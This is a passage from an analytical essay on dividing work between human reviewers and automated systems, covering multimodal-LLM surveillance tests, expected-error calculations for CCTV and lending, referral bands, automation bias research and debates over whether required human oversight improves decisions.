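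Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, found the opposite weakness. They cut footage from two sets of surveillance videos into clips of one to three seconds and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, whether each clip showed abnormal behaviour. They measured precision, the share of flagged clips that were abnormal, and recall, the share of abnormal clips that the model flagged. With a general instruction, the model flagged few clips, so it raised few false alarms but usually missed most of the abnormal clips. Precision was usually above 90 per cent, but recall was mostly below 10 per cent.

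Listing the events to look for, such as fighting or theft, greatly improved recall. With one instruction, recall on one-second clips rose from 5 to 40 per cent, while precision fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The best recall in any test was 53 per cent. These figures probably understate how well the model catches incidents, since a one-minute fight fills 20 three-second clips and the model needs to flag only one of them. But precision would be lower on a real street, where nearly every clip is normal and there are many more chances for false alarms.

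In the broadest recent test, Zhao and colleagues gave 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, 481 videos that led up to an accident and 259 in which nothing went wrong. The models received the footage in three-second windows and had to warn of an accident before it happened. On the strictest measure, a model succeeded only if its first warning came after the danger became visible, came at least a second before the accident, and correctly identified the cause. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this in 20 per cent of the videos. Models that did better on this measure also tended to raise more false alarms.

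Results varied with the setting. In driving videos, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a well-timed first warning in 6 per cent of the dangerous cases and a false warning in 82 per cent of the safe ones. In home and surveillance videos, the figures were 56 and 23 per cent. The researchers say this is because danger at home tends to look unusual, like flames or a stranger at half past two in the morning, while traffic just before a crash looks ordinary. Thieves also try to look ordinary, so crime may be closer to the driving case, but the test covered only accidents.

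### A human decision or a view of every screen

Macnish argued from the machine's lack of common sense that a person should decide on each alert and that she should still be able to watch every camera. The recent tests bear on these two conclusions differently, because deciding on each alert removes only false positives, while watching every camera can reveal false negatives.

When a model raises many false alarms, as in the Ring study and the accident test, a person needs to check each alert before anyone acts, and a blinkered operator can do that. Checking alerts achieves little when the model raises few alarms and misses most events. At several of the settings that Yao and colleagues tried, every clip that the model flagged was abnormal. An operator who reviewed only those clips would have had nothing to correct, and would have missed the 90 per cent or more of abnormal clips that the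 model did not flag. For open-ended watching, the evidence up to 2026 still supports Macnish's preference for the unblinkered operator, though some of the tests used small models, and newer models may do better.

The case for a human decision is weakest for single, well-defined events. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.8 Flash could detect falls in very low-resolution thermal video. In the laboratory, it raised no false alarms in 499 clips without a fall, but it missed about a third of the falls. Requiring a person to approve each alert would have prevented no errors in that test and would have delayed help. If the response is only a phone call to check on somebody, a carer could reasonably let the system make it unaided. The missed falls are a reason for someone to look in on the person anyway. Macnish expected better software to make the operator's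 wide view unnecessary first and leave her the decision, but in this case she could give up the decision instead.

Cost also affects how the work is divided. Zhao and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that continuous monitoring of one camera would cost up to $12,000 a day with Claude Opus 4.7. At that price, Glasgow's 420 monitors would cost about $5 million a day. Open models that the researchers ran themselves were far cheaper but took more than 100 seconds to process each three-second window. Checking a single clip costs much less. Each laboratory clip in the fall study cost less than half a cent. A control room could therefore use simple software to watch every camera and a large model to examine only the alerts. The large model would then do the second filtering, which Macnish reserved for the operator. The model in the accident test gave false warnings in 23 per cent of safe home and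 surveillance videos, so it was not yet good enough to replace the operator when the next step is to send a guard.

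## Comparing the expected errors of people, machines and combinations

Macnish argued for partial automation without counting the errors of any arrangement. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, had already given a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures in a system. It compares the severity of each kind of error multiplied by how often the error happens. They noted that it could also compare modes of automation. The criterion also works for CCTV and lending, if the "failure" is a thief or a borrower who will default.

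Counting only errors, the expected cost per case of any arrangement is

p × m × A + (1 − p) × f × B

Here p is the share of cases that are true targets, m is the share of targets that the arrangement misses, and f is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags. A is the cost of a miss, and B is the cost of a false alarm. If a person reviews cases, their time adds a third term, which is the number of reviews per case multiplied by the cost of each review. Because p, A and B are the same for every arrangement, an organisation comparing arrangements has to measure only the two error rates and the reviewing time for each.

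### Adding a reviewer to a filter

Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and 100 of them are pickpockets. Software flags 90 of the pickpockets and 999 (1 per cent) of the other 99,900 people. Under full automation, guards stop everyone the software flags. The table compares full automation with four other arrangements, using invented figures for the operators.

| Arrangement | What the operator does | Pickpockets stopped | Pickpockets missed | Innocent people stopped |
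|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Watches unaided | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Full automation | Nothing | 90 | 10 | 999 |
| Careful blinkered operator | Upholds 90% of correct alerts and 10% of false ones | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| Careless blinkered operator | Upholds 90% of all alerts | 81 | 19 | 899 |
| Careful unblinkered operator | Also finds 3 of the pickpockets that the software missed, but wrongly picks out 50 more people | 84 | 16 | 150 |

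If the software flags a share d of the targets and a blinkered operator upholds a share u of those alerts, together they catch a share d × u of the targets, which is never more than d. In the station this is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The operator also reduces false stops. The software flags 1 per cent of the people who are not pickpockets, and she upholds 10 per cent of those alerts, so guards stop only 0.1 per cent of these people. The share of pickpockets among the people guards stop rises from 8 per cent under full automation to 45 per cent with the careful operator.

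Removing the human reviewer would catch nine more pickpockets and stop 899 more innocent people. Full automation is therefore better only if missing one pickpocket is worse than making about 100 false stops, before counting the reviewer's pay. If she takes a minute per clip and is paid £20 an hour, reviewing the 1,089 alerts takes about 18 hours and costs £363. If a false stop costs £10, full automation becomes cheaper when a miss costs more than £959, compared with £999 without her pay.

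The break-even figure depends heavily on how rare the targets are. If there were 1,000 pickpockets and every rate stayed the same, the operator would let 90 go to spare 891 innocent people, so full automation would be better if a miss were more than about 10 times as bad as a false stop. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, found the same effect when comparing ways of having language models check credit memos for defects. Dividing the checks among three calls to the same model usually caught more defects than a single call, but raised more false alarms. On the three models where it caught more, dividing the checks was worthwhile if a miss was more than 0.4 to 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the model. However, 37 per cent of the test items were defective. If only 1 per cent had been, the break-even figures would have been 22 to 77. A trial with many staged thefts can therefore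 favour an arrangement that is a poor choice for a real street.

The careless operator upholds 90 per cent of both correct and false alerts, which amounts to discarding one alert in ten at random. She spares 100 innocent people and loses nine pickpockets, or about 11 innocent people spared for each pickpocket lost. She therefore improves on full automation only if a miss is less than about 11 times as bad as a false stop. But the alerts themselves contain about 11 innocent people for every pickpocket, so in that case switching the software off would be better still. Employing her is never the best choice, even if she works unpaid. Before counting her pay, the careful operator is better than both full automation and no system at all whenever a miss is between about 1.2 and 100 times as bad as a false stop. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two operators real reviewers resemble.

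### Recovering what the filter missed

An unblinkered operator catches more pickpockets than the software alone only if she finds more of those it missed than she wrongly lets go. In the station, she rejects nine correct alerts and the software misses only ten pickpockets, so she would have to find all ten. If she finds three, she still catches six fewer than full automation. She can add much more when the software misses most pickpockets. If it flagged only 10 of the 100, she would reject one correct alert and could look for the other 90. The video model that Yao and colleagues tested with a general instruction performed at roughly that level.

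*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports similar results from a simulation of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It compares two policies. Under the first, staff review only the cases that software flags. Under the second, they also give unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the software flagged 60 per cent of detectable errors instead of 80 per cent, 17 jurisdictions could reach the target with the first policy and 25 with the second. The second policy was more vulnerable to staff failing to correct flagged errors, because flagged cases got no further review.

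An operator with alerts may search the rest of the scene less well than she would without them. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people relied too much on the areas that software had marked, and their miss rate was 21 or 32 per cent depending on how the software presented its marks.

Instead of requiring the software and the operator to agree, a station could send a guard if either raised an alarm, which would catch more pickpockets but also stop more innocent people. Liu tested rules of both kinds by running the same check three times. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a single check caught 82.5 per cent of defects and wrongly flagged 1.3 per cent of sound items. Flagging an item if any of the three checks did so caught 92.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 2.9 per cent. Requiring two of the three caught 84.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent. If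 2 per cent of items were defective, the stricter rule would do less harm overall unless a miss was more than roughly 15 to 55 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the model. The figures come from repeated runs of one model, so they do not carry over to a person and a machine, but the same choice between rules arises there.

### When person and machine share evidence

The worked example uses the operator's error rates on flagged clips. Her error rates on passers-by in general would be the wrong ones to use, and probably too low, because the innocent people the software flags are the ones who look most like pickpockets. If she judges by the same signs as the software, she will also find it hard to tell them from pickpockets.

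A second judgement adds less when it shares the first one's errors, as a medical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows. A disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and a machine each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy patients. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, the chance that she is ill is 6.5 per cent. If both flag her and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1 per cent. If they always err on the same patients, it is still 6.5 per cent, because the second flag adds no information.

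People often treat shared evidence as if it were independent. Imagine a lending employee who sees a missed payment on a bank statement and then a poor credit score. The score may be poor because of that same missed payment, but she counts it as a second reason to refuse. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect and build a model of it. In the model, a person and a machine each estimate some quantity from a collection of clues. The precision of an estimate is the inverse of its variance, so it is higher when the estimates scatter less around the truth. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. Write t₀ for the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, h for the person's precision, a for the machine's, and T for the sum of all three. The average squared errors are then:

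- Person alone: 1/(t₀ + h)
- Machine alone: 1/(t₀ + a)
- Person with the machine's advice: 1/T + 2λa/T²

The last term is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears if the person and the machine share no clues. With t₀ and h both set to 1, the best arrangement depends on the overlap as follows:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with advice is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
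| 45% | Never | Machine's precision up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Up to 0.68 | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the person and the machine share much of their information, advice from a weak machine increases the person's expected error, because she learns little that is new and counts the shared information twice. Once the machine is precise enough, it has the lowest expected error on its own, however large the overlap. Amin and colleagues describe automation as ultimately unavoidable if machines improve but people do not get better at using them.

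That conclusion depends on correlation neglect. In the model, a person who weighed the evidence correctly would always do at least as well with the machine's advice as the machine would alone, so automation would never be the best choice. The model also assumes normally distributed errors, a squared-error loss that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and a person who knows how precise she and the machine are. It leaves out the cost of her time. Amin and colleagues suggest training people to notice the overlap between their information and the machine's, or designing machines to predict what people miss. For example, a lender could show employees which parts of a score come from documents they have already read.

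The model gives a reason to expect that a person and a machine together will sometimes do worse than the better of the two alone, and experiments have found such cases. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that people working with an alarm system have often been worse at telling real problems from false alarms than the system would have been alone. An organisation should therefore measure the errors of the combination directly, instead of calculating them from separate tests of the person and the software.

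### Referral bands

Where to set the limits of a referral band, the range of scores that goes to a person, depends on the reviewer as well as the software. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a simple rule. Let q be the probability that the machine is right, e the probability that the decision is still wrong after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from a wrong decision. Accepting the machine's output costs (1 − q) × L on average, while reviewing it costs e × L + c. Review is worthwhile only if

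q < 1 − e − c/L

Suppose a wrong decision costs a lender £500, a review costs £10 and the reviewer gets 8 per cent of cases wrong. The lender should refer a case only if the software is less than 90 per cent sure. If the reviewer gets 20 per cent wrong, the limit falls to 78 per cent, because above that level her review would not reduce errors enough to cover its cost.

When a miss and a false alarm have different costs, the band of probabilities in which review is worthwhile may lie far from the middle of the scale. In the station, suppose a miss costs £500, a false stop £10 and a review 33p, and the operator misjudges 10 per cent of pickpockets and 10 per cent of innocent people. The cheapest policy is to refer people whose probability of being a pickpocket is between 0.3 and 15 per cent. Above 15 per cent, it is cheaper for guards to stop the person without asking the operator, because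 she would let one pickpocket in ten go. With the careless operator, who upholds 90 per cent of cases whether or not the person is a pickpocket, review is never the cheapest choice, so there is no such band.

Methods that assume a perfect reviewer make the band too wide. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) chooses the two limits that give the best results within a fixed budget of reviews, but assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tests the effect of reviewer mistakes in a simulation based on an environmental monitoring task. The software alone was right in 92.7 per cent of cases. Referring cases as if the reviewer were perfect lowered this to 91.3 per cent when she was right 90 per cent of the time, and raised it to 93.6 per cent when she was right 95 per cent of the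 time. Taking her real accuracy into account reduced the loss but could not make up for a poor reviewer. The cases in the band are hard for the software, and if they are also hard for the reviewer, her average accuracy on all cases will overstate what referral achieves.

A referral band also depends on the software's confidence being calibrated, meaning that it is right in 90 per cent of the cases where it reports 90 per cent confidence. If a lender's software reports 95 per cent confidence in a set of cases but is right in only 80 per cent of them, it gets 20 per cent wrong without referring them to the reviewer, who would have got only 8 per cent wrong.

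*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives an example of how high scores can mislead. One language model answered questions about financial reports and another scored each answer from 0 to 1, with up to ten rounds of revision. The aim was to release answers without human review while keeping the error rate among them below 5 per cent. When answers were released after three consecutive scores of at least 0.90, the error rate was 8.2 per cent. With five consecutive scores of at least 0.95, it was still 5.7 per cent.

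Cho and Sun propose testing each release rule on answers that experts have judged. For each rule, they calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 5 per cent. If all of the first 45 answers were correct, for instance, that probability would be just under 10 per cent. The method requires stronger evidence than this because it tests 30 rules at once, and one of them might pass by luck. It then selects the passing rule that releases the most answers, and if no rule passes, every case goes to a person. The chance of selecting a rule with a true error rate above 5 per cent is at most 10 per cent.

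This protection requires many expert judgements. With 1,000 judged answers, the method approved no rule in 27 of 30 trials and released 2.5 per cent of answers on average. With 5,000, it released 24 per cent, of which about 1.2 per cent were wrong. The number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In a simulation with a 10 per cent limit, 600 judgements were enough when the gap was 5 percentage points, but a gap of 1 point required 16,300.

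The guarantee assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble those the system will later process, that nobody changes the software, and that the experts are right. In the case study, corrected benchmark answers replaced fresh expert verdicts. A single error limit is also unsuitable when targets are rare. Software that cleared all 100,000 people in the station would be wrong about only 0.1 per cent of them, but it would miss every pickpocket. An organisation would need to set separate limits for misses and false stops.

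### Errors that begin with the reviewer

Setting an error limit says nothing about how much harm each error does. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a measure that includes it:

expected loss = probability of a failure × probability that the failure leads to harm × average severity of the harm

Only the second factor depends on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah show that, under their assumptions, it equals the probability that the system acts on a faulty output. An organisation could estimate this probability from records of how quickly staff notice faulty outputs and how often they stop them.

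Their example is a lender with 1,000 applications a month, where 3 per cent of decisions involve a failure and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With high automation, 85 per cent of failures lead to harm, which costs $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15 per cent do, which costs $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, human review saves the lender $950,000 a month. These figures are assumptions, and nobody has yet tested the measure on real systems.

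The result is biased in favour of review because the measure counts only harm from system failures. In the station, it would leave out the nine pickpockets whom the careful operator wrongly lets go. In the lending example, the software handles 970 applications a month correctly. If reviewers wrongly changed 2 per cent of those decisions, and each mistake also cost $50,000, the added loss would be $970,000, more than the whole saving. The measure also uses the same failure rate for every level of automation. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the rate may differ, for example if a firm tests a system more carefully when no person will check its output.

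### Costs that fall on different people

All of these calculations add up costs as though one person bore them all. In the station, a pickpocket's victim loses a wallet, an innocent traveller who is stopped misses her train, and the employer pays the operator's wages. In the formula, a valuable enough wallet outweighs the missed train, although the traveller gets nothing in return. The result is also the same whether the 100 innocent people stopped are a cross-section of the public or all teenagers. The organisation that chooses the figures bears little of the harm from false stops, so it has a reason to set their cost low. The formula cannot be used to settle the moral question of whether the organisation may impose those errors on some people for the benefit of others.

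People can compare some arrangements without agreeing on how serious each type of error is. In the example, the careful blinkered operator catches more pickpockets than manual operation and stops fewer innocent people, so manual operation is worse however the two errors are weighted. An organisation can check whether this also holds within each age group or district. Where neither arrangement is better on both counts, the calculation shows how many more false stops one arrangement makes for each extra pickpocket it catches. A station that prefers full automation to the careful operator accepts 899 more false stops to catch nine more pickpockets, and it can be asked to defend that trade-off in public.

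Expected cost is one possible criterion, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss others. A station could set a maximum number of false stops and choose the arrangement that catches the most pickpockets within that limit. With a limit of 200 a day, it would choose the unblinkered operator, who catches 84 pickpockets, but with a limit of 120 it would have to choose the blinkered one, who catches 81.

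## When human reviewers correct the machine and when they do not

In the station example, it was often worth employing a careful operator but never a careless one. Both upheld the same share of correct alerts, and the only difference was that the careless operator let more false alerts through. Researchers have measured both rates in real reviewers, mostly pilots, plant operators and doctors.

### Four ways for a review to fail

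Suppose that lending software recommends refusing an applicant because it has found no regular income. Her bank statement shows a salary, paid under an unusual name. The employee reviewing the case could wrongly refuse her for any of three reasons:

- She sees the salary but trusts the software more than the statement. This is automation bias in the strict sense.
- She never opens the statement, because the software has been right for months. This is complacency.
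- She reads the statement but doesn't recognise the payment as a salary, because she is out of practice. This is loss of skill.

A fourth failure is overriding a correct output. For example, the software rightly recommends approving a loan applicant, but the employee refuses him because he reminds her of a borrower who defaulted.

The first three failures produce the same refusal letter but need different remedies. More time may help an employee who would have opened the statement if she could, but it does little for one who read it and discounted it.

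Automation bias and complacency are hard to separate in practice, because much of what researchers record as automation bias is a failure to check the machine's output. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system while an automated aid diagnosed each fault. When the diagnosis was wrong, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed it, depending on the study. Most of them had skipped at least one of the readings that would have exposed the mistake, and few participants who had checked them all followed the wrong diagnosis.

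In their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues also found signs of a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people opened the contradictory information but did not take it in. A lender's log may show that an employee opened the bank statement, but not that she read it attentively.

The level of automation had mixed effects. Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups. The first had no aid, the second got a diagnosis, the third got a diagnosis and a list of recommended actions, and the fourth had an aid that carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but the students with the most automated aid had the most trouble going back to manual control. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids.

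The 2014 review of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues, which Jamieson and Skraaning criticise, reported a less even pattern, in which more automation went with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed. This was especially so once the machine recommended an action as well as analysing the situation. An experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots flying in icy conditions, which Manzey and colleagues cite, had a similar result. Wrong advice harmed performance more when the aid recommended a response than when it only named the part of the aircraft that had iced up. These findings give a lender some reason to show its employees the evidence of risk without recommending refusal, though the experiments concerned aircraft and machinery.

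### Why a reliable machine can leave a worse reviewer

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens to the operators of chemical plants and aircraft when a computer takes over the routine work. The operators keep the tasks that the designer couldn't automate, and they also have to watch the computer and take over if it fails.

Both duties depend on skills that operators used to maintain through routine work. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After months of watching a computer do the job, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. He also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

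The same applies to knowledge, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators develop their understanding of a process only by using that understanding and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which later operators would never acquire. A lending office could have the same problem when an employee who assessed applications for ten years before the software arrived is replaced by one who sees only the referral band. The new employee may not know what an ordinary good application looks like.

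Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. This limit also matters for CCTV operators. Managers sometimes make staff keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If an organisation installed the machine because it makes better decisions than people do, the reviewer also has to judge decisions she could not have made as well herself. Bainbridge thought a reviewer could at most judge whether such decisions were acceptable in general terms. A lending employee, for example, cannot recalculate a score based on hundreds of variables, but she can notice that the bank statement belongs to somebody other than the applicant. Her review is most likely to help when she has information that the machine lacks.

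Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She based her argument on examples and earlier research, and did not measure how quickly reviewers of loans or benefit claims lose their skill.

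### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In a study of knee injuries, the same group of reviewers sometimes corrected the machine and was sometimes misled by it. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn ligament in 200 scans, once with the software's diagnosis and once without, in random order and 14 days apart. The clinicians also saw the patient's history and, in the assisted round, how confident the software was. The researchers had shown them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

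Clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent with the software. Wang and colleagues attributed 45.5 per cent of the remaining errors to automation bias, meaning that the clinician had been right without the software but went wrong after seeing its wrong diagnosis. This happened in 132 of 8,000 readings, while in 833 the clinician went from a wrong answer to a right one with the software's help.

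The 45.5 per cent is large partly because so few errors were left. There were about 1,020 errors in the unassisted round and 290 in the assisted one. If the software had prevented every other kind of error, automation bias would have accounted for 100 per cent of the remainder. Dividing the readings according to whether the software was right is more informative:

| | Software right (91% of readings) | Software wrong (9% of readings) |
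|---|---|---|
| Clinicians right without the software | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians right with the software | 99% | 67% |

When the software was wrong, seeing its diagnosis lowered the clinicians' accuracy by ten percentage points, but they still rejected two-thirds of its mistakes. They almost never overrode it when it was right. Clinicians using the software therefore did better than clinicians alone and better than the software alone, which was right in about 91 per cent of readings.

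Some of the 132 errors may have had causes other than automation bias. In about 60 readings, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one even though the software's diagnosis was wrong, so people sometimes change their minds for reasons other than the software's advice. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed thought the software had misled them, which suggests that asking reviewers about their own automation bias is a poor way to detect it.

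Radiologists did far worse in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues that tested participants with different amounts of experience. When a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions, their accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The radiologists and the knee clinicians both had the image in front of them, so access to the evidence does not guarantee a good review.

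### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, combinations beat people alone by a Hedges' *g* of 0.64, but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

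In the second comparison, the combination beat both people and the AI, by 0.46 on average, where people were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI, by 0.54, where the AI was better. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. When identifying birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine.

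This is a problem for partial automation, because organisations tend to buy software for tasks where it does better than their staff. The knee study shows that a combination can still outperform either alone in that situation, and results varied enormously between experiments. The standard is also demanding, because an organisation may not know beforehand whether its staff or its software would do better alone. These experiments measured performance by things like accuracy or speed, so an employee who noticed that an accurate program treated one group unfairly might get no credit for it.

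*Confirmation bias* (2025) challenges the result, pointing out that the original analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and again found that people and AI together did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The new analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so the original one from 2024 is the better guide to credit scores.

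Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical study in the 2024 analysis lasted one session, with a median of 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. In these conditions, people and machines together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12). Without feedback they did worse (−0.17), but the uncertainty intervals for both figures include zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes. The average result may not predict well how staff perform after years in the job, but years of reviewing can also bring complacency and loss of skill, which a single session is too short to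 produce.

### Reviewers who judge people

Most of this research is in medicine. A radiologist can often learn later what the patient had, while someone who rejects a job applicant seldom finds out how well the applicant would have done.

One experiment with recruiters supports the worry that better machines make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that Dell'Acqua (2022) gave some recruiters a high-quality AI system and others a deliberately imperfect one. Those with the better system read résumés less carefully and made worse assessments.

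*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which specialists in computer science and psychology checked student tests that a language model had marked. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the model was weak and concentrate there, or on borderline marks. The workshops recorded reviewers' experiences but did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

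In a field trial, a real judge also received an algorithm's advice in randomly chosen cases when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Imai and colleagues analysed the trial in 2023 and found no evidence that advice in one case affected the judge's later decisions. But they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect such an effect, so the result provides little evidence about whether judges grow complacent.

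### Green's argument and the reply to it

Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes the main steps of his argument. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but there is no empirical evidence that the policies improve decisions. Because they still seem to satisfy legal and philosophical principles, they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can then adopt a bad algorithm and avoid responsibility for its mistakes by pointing to the official who signed off each decision.

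A benefits office might hesitate to let software with a 10 per cent error rate stop people's payments, but it may go ahead if the rules allow this as long as an official approves each decision. If the official approves everything, claimants are worse off than they would be without the approval rule, because the office might then have kept its old procedure. Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of such reassurances "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how green they are.

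The claim about evidence is too strong if it means that reviewers never help. The knee clinicians rejected most of the software's mistakes, and people in general do better with AI than without it. But Green's conclusion depends only on a weaker premise, that an organisation can meet the requirement without showing that its own reviewers help. The recruiters and radiologists show why good results elsewhere cannot substitute for that evidence.

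Those who reply to Green mostly accept the risk and propose to improve the review. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can easily fail and that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. They define its effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. By this definition, a benefits official who approves everything is not providing effective oversight. Their framework sets out what an organisation has to arrange, including training and enough time for reviewers, and adds people who look for patterns across many decisions.

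The reply shows that review can be worth requiring, provided the organisation creates the right conditions and tests the outcome, but not that organisations will do so when it is easier just to have someone sign off. Green's argument still applies where nobody checks.

### Conditions for a useful review

Faas and colleagues take four general requirements from work by Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when it should change, control over her own attention, and the intention to do the job properly. Evidence for the specific measures that might meet these requirements is uneven.

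**Judging first.** A lender could ask an employee to record her own view before she sees the software's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with a machine more readily when they see its answer before forming their own. Berger and colleagues add that statistical combinations of independent human and machine judgements often outperform either alone. With the first view on record, the lender can also see when the employee changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's. Finding this out in the knee study took two rounds.

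The disadvantage is that the employee has to do the whole assessment. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer. A lender might therefore use the method only for a random sample of cases and for those where a mistake would do the most harm.

**Time per case.** The right amount of time depends on the task. The knee clinicians took 14 seconds per scan without the software and 9.4 seconds with it, and were more accurate with it. Reviewers need enough time to open and understand the evidence that could contradict the machine, and an organisation can measure this by timing staff who assess the same cases unaided. Extra time lets reviewers check that evidence but does not ensure that they do.

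**Planted cases.** An organisation can test reviewers by adding cases in which it knows the machine's output is wrong, and these cases may also teach reviewers to check. In the life-support experiments, people who had seen the aid fail during training were less likely to accept its diagnoses unchecked. Manzey and colleagues later found that a failure affected people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did. These findings give fairly direct support for showing reviewers real examples of the machine's mistakes, though the participants were not judging people and no study followed them for months.

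Reviewers need the authority to override the software without being penalized for using it. Suppose an employee has to write a report each time she overrides the software, and must explain any loan she approved that later goes bad. She has to do neither when she agrees with a refusal, so she has a strong incentive not to override the software even though she is allowed to. Among the dangers Gaube and colleagues describe is giving reviewers responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which can leave them to take the blame. A manager could make the incentives more equal by auditing a random sample of her agreements as closely as her overrides.

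The case for this measure rests more on reasoning about incentives than on experiments. Reviewers may also use their authority badly. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual.

**Feedback.** Berger and colleagues found some evidence that feedback helps, though its effect seems to depend on explanations. When people got explanations of the AI's output but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people got both, the combination tended to do better than either alone (0.30), although that estimate was uncertain. An explanation can make a wrong output more convincing to someone who has never learned how often such explanations are wrong.

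The evidence that explanations alone help reviewers is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, though in 2026 they found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in a medical study led by Sarah Jabbour, a systematically biased AI system lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and still lowered it by about nine when it explained its predictions.

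Lenders have difficulty giving reviewers feedback because they learn whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether refused applicants would have. An employee who wrongly upholds refusals could go years without discovering a mistake. Planted cases help too, because the lender already knows the right answer and can tell the employee the same day.

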